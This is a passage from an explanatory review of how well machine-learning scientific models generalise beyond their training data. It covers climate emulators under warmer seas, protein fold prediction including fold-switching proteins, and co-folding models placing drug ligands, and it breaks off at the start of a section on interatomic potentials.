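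A later version did better in tests by Chen, Leung and colleagues (2026), reported in *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model*. They ran 36-year simulations with seas 2 and 4 °C warmer, and 20 one-year simulations at each step from 1 to 4 °C. They regard 3 and 4 °C as outside the training distribution, because sea temperatures in most regions rarely vary by more than 2 °C from year to year. Global temperature, global rainfall and the main circulation patterns of the lower atmosphere responded much as they do in physics-based models, but the warming higher up and the circulation of the stratosphere differed.

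*AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison so far. It tested eight AI models, trained on ERA5 mostly up to 2014, with the sea surface warmed by 2 and 4 °C. Physics-based models and theory both imply that land should then warm more than the ocean. Some of the AI models need a sea temperature even for grid cells on land, where none exists, and their developers chose those values in different ways.

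| Model | Sea-temperature input over land | Response to warmer seas |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM-HRD | None needed; uses learned land values | Ocean warms as imposed, land warms more |
| DLESyM | Extended from nearby ocean, and warmed with it | Ocean warms as imposed, land warms more |
| ArchesWeather, ArchesWeatherGen | Fixed averages, not warmed | General warming, with no extra warming of land |
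| cBottle, MD-1.5 | Fixed values, not warmed | Ocean warms too little, land cools |
| ACE2.1-ERA5 | None needed; predicts land temperature itself | Ocean warms too little, land cools |

DLESyM did well without a physical core, but its result is less impressive than NeuralGCM's because its input already contained warmer values over land. The way developers filled in those land values does not fully explain the results, since ArchesWeather and cBottle both received fixed values and only cBottle predicted cooler land. There are no observations of a world with uniformly warmer seas, and the direct comparison used only one physics-based model. Even so, a prediction that land cools when the whole ocean warms is hard to defend.

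The three models that cooled the land also captured the observed warming of 2015–2024 less well than the others. Henn and colleagues had not allowed carbon dioxide as an input, because it rises so steadily that a network can infer the date from it. In *ACE2*, Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues (2024) found that an earlier version of ACE2 that did receive it reproduced the temperature trends of the past 80 years. But its responses were not entirely realistic when they changed sea temperature and carbon dioxide separately. An emulator can match past warming by relying on two inputs that rose together, yet respond unrealistically when only one of them changes.

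A physical core doesn't remove this problem. In Gan Zhang's runs with historical sea temperatures, a version of NeuralGCM without a carbon dioxide input warmed only a third as fast as ERA5.

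## Can structure predictors handle protein folds they have not seen?

Structure predictors can often predict a fold that was missing from their training data if they have many related sequences to work from. They do much worse on proteins that have two folds and on proteins that fold differently from their close relatives. Here they tend to return the familiar structure, sometimes with high confidence, much as the climate emulators drifted towards the temperatures of their training years.

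### How a predictor works out a fold

AlphaFold2 (Jumper et al., 2021) first searches sequence databases for relatives of the target protein and lines them up position by position in a multiple sequence alignment. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often survives only when the other changes to fit, so the two positions tend to mutate together across many relatives. Lee and Porter (2026) report in *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* that about 98 per cent of such coupled amino acids are close together in space.

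One part of the network, the Evoformer, turns the alignment into a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids, which the network can use to estimate the distance between them. Another part, the structure module, uses the table and the target's own sequence to place the atoms. The network then feeds the result back in and repeats the calculation a few times, a step called recycling.

Correlated mutations give only an outline of a protein's structure. The network fills in the rest from regularities in the structures it trained on, such as how tightly a helix winds or how strands lie side by side to form a sheet. It needs an alignment of at least about 32 sequences to do this reliably.

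A predictor can encounter a new sequence with a known fold, an entirely new fold, or a protein already in the archive that adopts a second fold when conditions change. Lee and Porter estimate that perhaps 4 to 5 per cent of proteins switch folds like this.

New folds have become hard to find. *CATH*, a classification of protein structures, grew from 1,349 folds to 2,081 when its curators added those found among more than 200 million AlphaFold predictions. *Protein Language Models Spawn New-to-Nature Structures*, a chapter of a Caltech thesis, calculates this as three or four new folds per million predictions. AlphaFold evidently produces folds that nobody had catalogued, but the count cannot show whether they are correct, because most of these proteins have no experimental structure to compare with.

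### Withholding whole classes of structure

The best evidence that these networks can generalise to new folds comes from removing folds from the training data, as Sun and colleagues did with cyclones. DeepMind had published AlphaFold2 without its training code, so Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024), in *OpenFold*, rebuilt it and trained it from scratch on about 132,000 distinct structures. Their version matched AlphaFold2's accuracy and reached about 90 per cent of that accuracy in 3 per cent of the training time, which made it practical to retrain the network many times with parts of the data missing.

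They used CATH to decide what to remove. Its broadest level, class, groups proteins by their proportions of helices and sheets. The next level has 42 architectures, which describe how the helices and sheets are arranged in space. The level below has 1,385 topologies, which also account for how the chain connects them and roughly correspond to folds.

In one experiment, the researchers withheld 100 topologies, trained the network on all or some of the others, and tested it on one protein from each withheld topology. In another, they withheld five architectures and tested the network on 20 proteins from each. For the most severe test, they trained one network on proteins made mainly of helices and another on proteins made mainly of sheets, then tested both on proteins with plenty of helices and sheets. None of the networks received templates, which are known structures of related proteins that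 AlphaFold2 can use as a guide.

Each prediction received a score from 0 to 1 for how well it reproduced the distances between nearby parts of the chain. For comparison, the first AlphaFold, which won the 2018 blind test, had a median score of 0.62 in it. A network trained on 5 per cent of the available topologies, or about 2,000 proteins, scored nearly 0.6 on the withheld ones. So did a network trained on a single architecture. The networks trained mainly on helices or mainly on sheets scored above 0.7 on proteins with both.

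Those experiments each used different test proteins, so Ahdritz and colleagues also tested all the networks on the same set of nearly 200 recent structures.

| Share of the remaining groups used in training | Topologies withheld | Architectures withheld |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.806 | 0.795 |
| 50% | 0.786 | 0.763 |
| 10% | 0.678 | 0.627 |
| 5% | 0.567 | 0.586 |

Removing half of the folds from the training set barely affected performance, but removing nine-tenths of them hurt it. The variety of folds also mattered more than the number of proteins, since a network trained on 6,400 proteins from a tenth of the folds did worse than one trained on 5,000 proteins picked at random.

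The scores make the networks look somewhat better than they are. A score based on nearby distances can be fairly high even if distant parts of the protein are in the wrong places. Both networks also had some exposure to the structure they were meant to lack, since the "mainly helix" proteins, for example, contain some sheet. When Ahdritz and colleagues gave the helix-trained network a protein consisting almost entirely of sheets, it failed to form them properly and put a small helix in one part of the chain. The sheet-trained network made the opposite mistake on a helical protein, though both networks got the general shape roughly right.

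Ahdritz and colleagues conclude that the network learns mostly from local patterns, such as short fragments and single helices, and depends fairly little on the overall fold. If so, a new fold is mostly a new arrangement of familiar pieces. The researchers also removed only structures, not sequences. Every test protein still came with its alignment, and the correlated mutations in it carried information about the fold that was missing from training. They caution that nobody has shown the same design to work without that signal.

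### Blind tests

Every two years, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) gives research groups the sequences of proteins whose structures are not yet public. In the 2024 round, CASP16, the assessors split the single protein chains of the main phase into 74 units. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best model had the right fold for all 74.

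That result reflects the whole field, since "best" means the best of all the models submitted by well over a hundred groups and servers. Nearly all groups did well on most units, but many did not on the difficult ones, and most were poor at picking out their own best model. Accuracy rose with alignment depth. Viral proteins were among the harder targets because some of them evolve fast and their alignments tend to be shallow. *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* (2025) found that AlphaFold 3, the 2024 successor to AlphaFold2, outscored the older version on easier targets but not on harder ones.

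CASP16 is weaker evidence on new folds than its perfect record suggests. In 2022, CASP's assessors stopped treating proteins without a usable template as a separate category. *Practical Outcomes From CASP16 for Users in Need of Biomolecular Structure Prediction* (2025) attributes the success mainly to targets at least distantly related to a known structure, and advises caution with proteins that have no such relation. Most of these units therefore tested predictors on new sequences whose folds were already in the archive in some form, so the OpenFold experiments remain the better guide to how predictors handle folds missing from it.

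The organisers concluded that progress had reached a plateau. For the 2026 round, CASP asked experimenters for harder cases, including proteins with shallow alignments and those from viruses and parasites (*17th Community Wide Experiment on the Critical Assessment of Techniques*, 2026). Mao and Yang (2026) reported for the news agency Xinhua, in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first on single chains. The team's system runs several prediction engines side by side and chooses among their results. The ranking only compares groups with one another, so it does not show how often any of them predicted an unfamiliar fold correctly.

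### Proteins with two folds

RfaH, a protein that helps the bacterium *E. coli* read its genes, ends in a section that forms a bundle of helices while the protein is idle. When RfaH binds to the gene-reading machinery and a particular stretch of DNA, that section refolds into a sheet. Both folds have the same sequence, so a predictor that returns one structure per sequence will miss one of them.

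*AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* (Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues, 2024) tested 92 fold-switching proteins. Both folds of each protein were in OpenFold's training data, and so probably in AlphaFold2's. The study ran AlphaFold2 in several modes, and AlphaFold 3 with as many of the natural binding partners as its server allowed. It also ran two methods designed to make AlphaFold2 predict other structures. SPEACH_AF masks parts of the alignment, and AF-cluster splits the alignment into groups of similar sequences and makes predictions from each group.

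Across more than 280,000 predictions, the AlphaFold methods together found both folds for 32 of the 92 proteins, or 35 per cent. AF-cluster found both for 18, AlphaFold2's standard version for 11 and AlphaFold 3 for only seven. The criterion was lenient because it required only one roughly correct prediction of each fold, and AF-cluster had more than 2,000 attempts per protein on average. A lack of information in the alignments explains only part of the failure. An earlier analysis had found correlated mutations specific to each fold in 56 of the proteins, yet the AlphaFold2 methods still missed one of the folds in 35 of these.

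Selecting AF-cluster's structures by AlphaFold2's confidence scores increased the share of wrong structures and discarded many correct ones. About 30 per cent of all the structures matched neither fold, compared with nearly 70 per cent of the highest-ranked ones.

Chakravarty and colleagues then made roughly 280,000 more predictions for seven proteins outside the training data and counted one success. Five of the seven were distant relatives of *E. coli* RfaH that also switch folds. AlphaFold2 and AlphaFold 3 predicted the helical form for only one of these, the closest relative of the *E. coli* protein. AF-cluster predicted helices for four of the five, but with very low confidence, and it also predicted them for two relatives that do not switch folds.

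One success in seven proteins is too little evidence to establish that AlphaFold does worse outside its training data. If the true success rate were 35 per cent both inside and outside the training data, seven proteins would yield one success or none about 24 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent confidence interval for one in seven runs from less than 1 per cent to 58 per cent, and it is probably too narrow because it counts five members of one protein family as independent cases.

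Most of the folds that AlphaFold missed were probably not new to it. Its training data probably included the helical form of *E. coli* RfaH and a relative of Sa1, an engineered protein that switches between two folds with temperature. AlphaFold missed the fold that Sa1 shares with that relative, and 98.8 per cent of the predictions had the other fold. A later method, AFsample2, did find the shared fold. Only BCCIPα, a human protein, had a structure unlike anything in the archive. For the other six proteins, the difficulty was in connecting a new sequence with a second fold that was probably in AlphaFold's training data.

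### Remembered or worked out?

Chakravarty and colleagues argue that AlphaFold2 memorised some of the structures it predicts. Their most detailed case is the protein RfaH. On the first pass through the network, when information about related proteins comes only from the alignment, AlphaFold2 predicts a sheet for the protein's end section. With each round of recycling, that section becomes more helical until it resembles the idle form. AlphaFold2 samples the alignment afresh in each round, so the researchers fed in each sample separately, without recycling. They got a sheet every time, which means the alignment alone could not account for the helices.

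Chakravarty and colleagues also gave AlphaFold2 the sequence of the end section alone, without an alignment of related sequences. All 25 predictions were bundles of helices, but in the laboratory the isolated section forms a sheet. AlphaFold2 likewise predicted the paired form of XCL1, an immune-system protein, from its sequence alone. Without an alignment, the network had no correlated mutations to use, so the researchers infer that it was reproducing structures memorized in training.

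A model that predicts a structure from a single sequence has not necessarily memorized that structure. AlphaFold can fold a small fraction of natural proteins without an alignment, and Yuan and colleagues take this as a sign that it has learned general physical and chemical rules of folding. Lee and Porter report a result for RfaH that supports this view. CFold, a version of AlphaFold2 that was never trained on RfaH's helical form, also predicts helices from the isolated sequence. A network can evidently predict the helical bundle without having seen it, perhaps because the sequence has a local preference for helices.

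CFold is a better test of memorisation than the single sequences. Bryant and Noé created it by retraining the AlphaFold2 network on one conformation per protein and withholding the alternatives. It still predicted 57 per cent of the withheld conformations, mostly ones that involve small or moderate movements. Schafer and Porter (2025), in *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations*, then tested CFold on fold switchers, and it failed consistently. Given RfaH's full alignment, AlphaFold2 ends up with helices, but CFold predicts only the sheet. AlphaFold2 had probably trained on the helical structure, which may explain the difference. However, CFold also trained on fewer structures overall, so some of its failures may come from being a weaker network.

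Wayment-Steele and colleagues, who developed AF-cluster, argue instead that AlphaFold2 uses correlated mutations in the alignments. For 12 of 345 groups of related sequences, it predicted a correct fold of RfaH or of Mad2, another fold-switching protein, at least half the time. Its success rate fell when they shuffled the columns of the alignments, which should destroy correlated mutations. Lee and Porter ran CFold on the same 12 groups and got no correct structure in 1,200 attempts.

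Both results can be right, because AlphaFold2 may need the correlated mutations as a cue and also need to have been trained on the structure they point to. Most of the evidence for memorisation comes from Porter's laboratory at the US National Institutes of Health, and independent groups have tested far fewer fold switchers. Still, the CFold results suggest that prior exposure is close to necessary for predicting large changes of fold.

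### When relatives mislead

A deep alignment helps only if the relatives share the target's fold. *Proteins with alternative folds reveal blind spots in AlphaFold-based protein structure prediction* (Chakravarty, Lee and Porter, 2024) describes several proteins that do not meet this condition. BCCIPα shares about 80 per cent of its sequence with BCCIPβ, another version of the same human protein, but their structures differ by more than 12 ångströms. AlphaFold2 and AlphaFold 3 both predict the BCCIPβ structure for BCCIPα, probably because that structure was in their training data. Human pro-interleukin-18, the precursor of an immune signal, has a different structure from the mature protein, but both AlphaFold versions confidently predict the mature structure for it.

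These proteins are small examples of a novel regime, because the usual relation between sequence and structure no longer holds. They are also harder to spot than proteins with no known relatives, whose shallow alignments are a warning sign. BCCIPα is a less certain example because experimenters solved its structure while it was attached to another protein, and it might look like BCCIPβ when alone. However, adding the partner to the prediction did not improve it.

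Cutting a protein short can mislead a predictor in the same way. One CASP16 target came from a bird virus that makes a single long chain and then cuts it into separate proteins. The experiment used a piece containing the end of one protein and only part of the next. Most groups predicted a long helix for the second part, as in the complete protein, but in the experimental structure that stretch folds back and joins a sheet. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the truncation caused the change. Four of one group's five models did resemble the experimental structure.

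### Stable proteins with irregular shapes

Proteins designed from scratch have no evolutionary relatives, so a network must rely mostly on its learned regularities to predict their structures. Natural proteins often have slightly irregular versions of a fold, with a tilted helix or a bent sheet, that suit them to a particular function. Deep-learning design tools usually produce regular versions. *An improved model for prediction of de novo designed proteins* (Orr, Crilly and colleagues, 2025) used physics-based methods to design irregular versions instead, and its experiments yielded 5,996 stable proteins.

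Deep-learning predictors made these designed proteins look more regular than they were. This error is subtler than a wrong fold, but it matters in enzyme design because an enzyme's function can depend on small differences in geometry. The comparison presumably relies on the intended shape for most of the proteins, since solving thousands of structures by experiment would take years. The intended shape may not match the real one, because a stable protein does not always fold exactly as designed.

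Orr and colleagues then trained AlphaFold2 further on irregular designs. The new version reproduced the variety of shapes, including in thousands of designs from five fold families that were absent from the extra training. The bias therefore seems to come largely from the data and can be reduced without a new type of network. However, AlphaFold2's original training may have included natural proteins with the same folds, so this tested unfamiliar geometry more than unfamiliar folds.

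### Changing 40 per cent of a protein

A predictor that has learned how sequence determines structure should change its prediction when the sequence is heavily altered. *Structural Memorization in AlphaFold*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), tested AlphaFold 3 on 200 proteins by replacing or deleting amino acids. The predicted structures hardly changed when up to 40 per cent of the amino acids were replaced, even when the replacements were chosen to destabilise the protein. Deleting 10 per cent also had little effect. The predictions hardly changed even for small fold-switching proteins that experiments have shown to change fold after such mutations.

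The paper concludes that AlphaFold "relies heavily on memorized templates rather than biophysical reasoning". An earlier version, *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, qualified this claim with "may".

A network could predict the original fold for a heavily mutated protein without having memorised any particular structure. Natural proteins that share 60 per cent of their amino acids nearly always share a fold, so a network that ignores a 40 per cent difference will usually be right about proteins in the archive of known structures. Those natural differences have survived evolution, unlike deliberately harmful mutations, but the archive holds almost no sequences too damaged to fold. Training therefore rewards a network for finding the natural fold of a protein's family and gives it little chance to learn what damage does. The alignment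 of related sequences may add to the effect, because most of the input is unchanged if a database search with the mutated sequence still finds the original family.

The OpenFold experiments are also evidence against treating insensitivity to mutations as proof of memorization, since those networks predicted roughly correct structures for folds absent from their training data. A more direct test would withhold a protein family from training and then mutate its members. If the predictions still did not change, memorization of that family's structure could not be the reason.

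Failures on fold switchers are harder to excuse than failures on proteins that are merely damaged, because a mutated protein that adopts another stable fold has a correct structure to predict. AlphaFold 3's failure to predict it shows that the network does not reliably work out a structure from the individual sequence. The experiment cannot establish whether it falls back on a remembered structure or on the consensus of the protein's family.

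The study's findings on AlphaFold 3's confidence scores are more troubling in practice. The scores picked out the most accurate of its structures at most 35 per cent of the time, and they tracked the quality of the best matching template in the training data more closely than the accuracy of the prediction. Even a good score would correlate somewhat with template quality, because proteins with well-studied relatives are easier to predict. But the score that AlphaFold 3 uses to rank its structures also stayed high as the mutations accumulated, up to the 40 per cent level. A designer who uses AlphaFold to check whether an altered protein will still fold could therefore get a high score for one that will not.

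ESMFold, which replaces the alignment with a language model trained on protein sequences, changed its predictions more in response to the mutations. This greater sensitivity does not establish greater accuracy, because it is unknown whether the altered structures match what the mutated proteins do.

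## Can structure predictors place drug molecules in unfamiliar proteins?

Structure predictors usually place a drug molecule correctly if their training data contain a similar molecule in a similar position, and usually fail otherwise. Among the main benchmark's least familiar cases, AlphaFold 3 places only about a quarter of molecules correctly. Newer models seem to do better, perhaps reaching half. Older docking programs do well on unfamiliar cases mainly when someone supplies the protein's correct shape.

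### Pockets, poses and affinity

Most drugs are small molecules that bind to a protein, often in a hollow on its surface known as a pocket. Chemists call the bound molecule a ligand, and its position, orientation and shape in the pocket its pose. Binding affinity is how tightly the ligand binds. One measure of it is the dissociation constant K_d, the ligand concentration at which half the protein molecules have a ligand bound. Researchers usually quote

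pK = −log₁₀ K_d,

with K_d in moles per litre, so a drug with a pK of 8 binds ten times more tightly than one with a pK of 7.

Docking programs have predicted poses for decades. They take a known protein structure, usually hold it rigid, try many poses and score each with an approximate formula for the forces between protein and ligand. A co-folding model instead takes the protein's sequence and the ligand's chemical structure and predicts both shapes together, so the pocket can adapt to the ligand. AlphaFold 3, Boltz-1, Chai-1 and Protenix work this way. They build each structure from random noise, as GenCast does with weather forecasts, so repeated runs can give different poses.

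The usual test of a pose is the root mean square deviation of the ligand's n atoms,

RMSD = √((1/n) Σ |xᵢ − yᵢ|²),

where xᵢ and yᵢ are an atom's predicted and true positions after the two binding sites have been lined up. By convention, a pose is correct if this is below 2 ångströms. That is fairly lenient. Dobles, Jovic and colleagues (2025), in *Pearl*, show a pose that passes at 1.99 ångströms with one of its rings flipped, so that it misses an important contact with the protein. A low RMSD can also hide a badly predicted pocket. Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, therefore also require a score above 0.8 for how well a prediction reproduces the distances between protein and ligand atoms. About 8 per cent of the predictions they examined passed on RMSD but failed on this score.

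### Why a later date does not make a case new

AlphaFold 3 placed 80.5 per cent of ligands within 2 ångströms of their experimental positions on PoseBusters, a widely used test set, according to *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery*. Test sets like this include only structures released after a model's training cutoff. But chemists often work on the same protein for years, changing a few atoms of a drug at a time, and each new version can produce another entry in the Protein Data Bank. Škrinjar and colleagues found 171 structures of one coronavirus protein, the main protease, bound to different small molecules, all released after the September 2021 training cutoff.

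Release dates are also a problem, because experimenters can deposit a structure long before the archive publishes it. *BioEmu2* (2026) dropped 584 complexes from its tests because they were deposited by the cutoff but released after it.

Škrinjar and colleagues built Runs N' Poses, a benchmark that sorts 2,600 later complexes by their similarity to the training data. They searched the earlier archive for the closest match to each complex, and calculated similarity by multiplying the overlap between the two ligand poses by the share of the pocket that the two proteins have in common. If the ligands overlap by 80 per cent and the proteins share half the pocket, the similarity is 40 out of 100. Three-quarters of the ligands scored above 50. So did 87 per cent of the complexes in PoseBusters, which helps to explain the high success rates there.

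Success falls almost in a straight line as similarity decreases. Walters, in *Three Papers Demonstrating That Cofolding Still Has a Ways to Go*, notes that success drops noticeably below the 80 to 90 per cent of earlier reports once similarity is under 80, so the most familiar complexes are at roughly that level. In the least familiar group (similarity of 0 to 20), AlphaFold 3 placed only 23.3 per cent of ligands correctly, according to Clinical Laboratory International. This group is small, and *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) could compare four models on only 90 of its ligands. A success rate of 23 per cent on 90 cases has a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

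To test whether unfamiliar complexes are inherently harder, Škrinjar and colleagues took each ligand out of its experimental structure and used a docking program to put it back. This worked about equally well at every level of similarity. The co-folding models usually found the right pocket and modelled it fairly well. They struggled mainly with new poses in otherwise familiar pockets.

When the researchers copied the ligand's pose from the closest training complex and fixed the clashes, the result came close to AlphaFold 3 on cases highly similar to the training data, especially when judged on RMSD alone. *Evaluation of Physics-Based Pose Prediction and the Role of Receptor Flexibility* reports a similar result from a blind challenge on coronavirus main protease, where several co-folding entries exceeded 80 per cent but a baseline that only fitted ligands to known reference poses reached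 about 70 per cent.

Training on more data of the same kind did not clearly improve predictions of new poses. Boltz-2 was trained on over 25,000 more archive entries than its predecessor, Boltz-1. More of the test complexes therefore resembled its training data, but at a given level of similarity it did no better than Boltz-1. Models did somewhat better on ligands that occur in many different proteins, such as the molecules that help enzymes work, so the variety of the data may matter more than the quantity.

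*zPocket* (Portnoi, Keys and colleagues, 2026) introduced PocketWatch in October, a test set that complements the earlier Runs N' Poses. PocketWatch sorts unseen pockets by how similar they are to known ones in sequence and structure. It tests whether a method can find a pocket, but not whether it can place a ligand there.

### Destroying the binding site

In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) of the University of Basel tested co-folding models on unfamiliar proteins, whose binding sites they had altered so that the ligand should no longer bind. They began with CDK2, a human enzyme that binds ATP, the cell's energy carrier. They tried three ways of changing the 11 amino acids that touch ATP, and gave the new sequences to AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1.

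For a physics-based prediction, they also simulated the atoms' movements and calculated how likely ATP was to be in the pocket.

| Change to the 11 amino acids | Chance that ATP is bound, in simulation | What the co-folding models predicted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | All four put ATP in the pocket |
| All replaced with glycine, which has almost no side chain | 0.42 | All four kept the same binding mode |
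| All replaced with phenylalanine, which is bulky and repels water | 0.00 | Two kept ATP entirely in the pocket; the others moved it but still favoured the site |
| Each replaced with an amino acid of very different size and polarity | 0.00 | ATP stayed in the original site, in much the same pose |

The two lower rows provide the strong evidence. Some of those predictions had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible. The glycine test is much weaker evidence because ATP still binds fairly often in the simulation, so a model that leaves it in place is not clearly wrong.

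The models did respond to some changes in the ligand. When Masters and colleagues replaced ATP's negatively charged tail with positively charged groups, which the pocket should repel, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 eventually moved the molecule partly out of the pocket. RoseTTAFold All-Atom and Chai-1 hardly moved it. In another test, the researchers gradually blocked the parts of a glucose molecule that form hydrogen bonds. Chai-1 expelled the glucose after the first change, which they count as the expected response. Yet in their simulation the glucose was still bound 81 per cent of the time after that change and came loose only after the second, so Chai-1 expelled it too early.

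They then altered the binding sites of 285 other complexes and ran AlphaFold 3 on them. More than half of the ligands it had originally placed correctly stayed in the same pose. Confidence scores were little help in spotting these cases. Among predictions with a confidence above 80, between 42 and 52 per cent still had the original pose after the alterations, compared with 78 per cent when the sites were unaltered.

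A co-folding model has to place the ligand somewhere because it cannot predict that the two molecules do not bind, but it could still have moved the ligand elsewhere on the protein or lowered its confidence. Masters and colleagues suspect that the alignment of related sequences is partly to blame, since it probably hardly changes when the binding site does. The alignment may also be part of the reason AlphaFold 3 fails to account for mutations when predicting folds. Nobody made these altered proteins in a laboratory, so the evidence against the models comes from the simulations and basic chemistry, which is probably enough for a pocket packed with bulky side chains.

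Structure predictors can make physically impossible predictions even without a ligand. George Makhatadze of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute tested several, and AlphaFold2 and RoseTTAFold2 both produced implausible structures for altered sequences (RPI, 2026). ESMFold and the similar OmegaFold made fewer such errors. None of the tools did well on proteins with amino acids whose charge changes when they gain or lose a proton. Every tool's estimates of its own accuracy were also too high. The study did not test drug placement, but charges like these often hold a ligand in its pocket, as they hold ATP in CDK2.

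### Predicting how tightly a drug binds

Drug designers need to know a molecule's binding affinity as well as its pose. Some co-folding models, including Boltz-2 and Nesso-1, predict both, and Yazdani-Jahromi, Padhi and Garibay (2026), in *MIRAGE*, tested whether such models can predict affinity for unfamiliar proteins. They grouped proteins into families by sequence and counted each family's structures in a version of PDBbind, a collection of complexes with measured affinities, that runs to 2019. They calculated the correlation between predicted and measured pK at each level of family size.

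Correlations tend to be higher when the measured values are more spread out, as they are in well-studied families. To prevent this from favouring those families, the researchers used only complexes with a pK between 4.5 and 8.0.

The main control was a random forest, a simple machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. It received a description of the ligand and the proportion of each amino acid in the protein, but no structure. It was never trained on the protein family it was tested on. Another control predicted affinity from the most similar ligands in other families, and a third used only the ligand's molecular weight.

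| Method | 1 structure in family | 6–20 | 81–300 | 301 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nesso-1 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Boltz-2 | −0.03 | −0.01 | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| Random forest | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Similar ligands | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Molecular weight | −0.03 | −0.10 | 0.07 | −0.01 |

For Nesso-1, the gap between the largest and smallest families is 0.45, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.28 to 0.61. The gap hardly changes when the researchers weight all families equally or exclude proteins that appear more than once. Boltz-2's gap of 0.62 is much less certain, with an interval of 0.13 to 1.02, because the researchers ran out of computing time after 583 of 3,360 complexes. Boltz-2's interval includes zero when they weight all families equally.

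The evidence that the controls outperform the models on novel families is also weaker than the evidence that the models depend on familiar ones. Across families with five structures or fewer, and without the limits on pK, the random forest reached a correlation of 0.41 and Nesso-1 reached 0.32. The interval for the difference, 0.007 to 0.167, barely excludes zero. The random forest's lead over Boltz-2 was larger, at 0.20, but its interval, −0.02 to 0.41, includes zero. The random forest also had the advantage of learning from other families in the same collection, with the same mix of laboratory measurements.

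"Novel" here means rare. All the test complexes date from 2019 or earlier, so the models may have trained on some of the structures in the smallest families. That makes the low correlations more striking, but the test does not measure how the models perform on a protein with no relatives in the training data.

A model can score well with little information about drugs. In a random split of the data, predicting the average affinity of each protein's family gives a correlation of 0.56, close to Nesso-1's overall 0.59. That method predicts the same affinity for every drug on a given protein, so it can't help a designer choose between two of them.

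### What newer models recover

Developers have responded to the benchmarks with better models. Dobles and colleagues at Genesis Molecular AI trained their model, Pearl, on many artificial complexes that they generated with physics-based methods. In a trial with a smaller version, accuracy rose steadily as they added more of these complexes. Pearl produced an accurate and physically valid pose for 85 per cent of the Runs N' Poses complexes they used, compared with 74 per cent for AlphaFold 3, and it generally did better on the least familiar groups too. However, it got only 62 per cent right among 111 structures from the company's own drug projects. They acknowledge that Pearl still reproduces memorised poses and loses accuracy on unfamiliar cases.

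Isomorphic Labs (2026), which developed AlphaFold 3 with Google DeepMind, reports a larger gain for its new system, IsoDDE. On the least familiar group in Runs N' Poses, IsoDDE succeeded 50 per cent of the time, more than twice as often as AlphaFold 3, according to Clinical Laboratory International. Isomorphic Labs also says that IsoDDE can predict affinity better than physics-based calculations that start from an experimental structure. Both companies tested their own models. Isomorphic Labs' announcement also gives only overall affinity scores, and MIRAGE is a reason to ask how many of the proteins were familiar.

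Pearl's figures also count a prediction as a success if any of five poses is correct, but a chemist without the experimental answer has to pick one. *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (Broster, Popovic and colleagues, 2026) found that confidence scores are little help in choosing. Averaged over seven co-folding models, the pose with the highest confidence score out of 25 was correct 60.4 per cent of the time, compared with 58.6 per cent for a random pose. In about three-quarters of cases the 25 poses were all correct or all incorrect, so the choice made no difference.

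Adding physics at the last step mainly makes poses look more realistic. Boltz-1x steers Boltz-1's predictions away from overlapping atoms and other impossible geometry, and Škrinjar and colleagues found that this fixes most of these errors. But Boltz-1x places no more ligands correctly than Boltz-1, and its success depends just as much on similarity to the training data.

Evolutionary information can make a much bigger difference. Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues ran Boltz-2 on 50 proteins that were the only members of their families in PDBbind. Adding an alignment of related sequences raised the number of correctly placed ligands from one to 23. On 50 proteins from the largest families, the success rate was 66 per cent with or without the alignment. Alignments may make models overlook a ruined binding site, but models also rely heavily on them for unfamiliar proteins.

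### Does docking do better on the same cases?

The docking program smina placed 62 per cent of ligands correctly on those 50 unfamiliar proteins, compared with 46 per cent for Boltz-2. But smina started from the experimental protein structure with the pocket already shaped around the ligand, which nobody has for a new drug. Smina also did better on the familiar proteins, at 86 per cent, so some of the drop on unfamiliar ones comes from something other than learning. Its affinity scores do not improve with family size, but they are poor throughout, with an overall correlation of about 0.1.

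Docking loses much of its advantage when it uses a predicted protein structure. When Škrinjar and colleagues docked ligands into AlphaFold 3's own protein structures, success again fell as similarity to the training data decreased, mostly because the pockets were slightly the wrong shape. They think an experienced chemist could do considerably better by preparing each protein by hand.

When the protein is well known and only the ligands are new, co-folding models can beat docking. *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* tested AlphaFold 3, Boltz-2 and Chai-1 on new ligands for one coronavirus protein. Each model placed more than half of them within 2 ångströms and beat the docking program DOCK3.7. The ranking can change when poses must also be physically possible. For lipids, *The LiPP Benchmark Set for Modeling Lipid–Protein Complexes* found that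 AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 beat docking on RMSD for unseen complexes, but most AI methods fell behind the docking program AutoDock Vina once physically impossible poses counted as failures.

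## Do machine-learned interatomic potentials hold outside the chemistry they sampled?

Machine-learned interatomic potentials are usually accurate for new combinations of familiar elements. They do worse when atoms are squeezed together or have few neighbours, and related models can fail outright on an element whose chemistry is unlike anything in their training data. The first potentials to cover most of the periodic table also predicted nearly every material to be too soft, largely because they were trained on crystals near equilibrium. Developers have since added distorted and high-temperature structures to the training data, and the leading potentials of late 2026 make much smaller errors than the ones tested in the best-known studies of failure.

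### The potential energy surface

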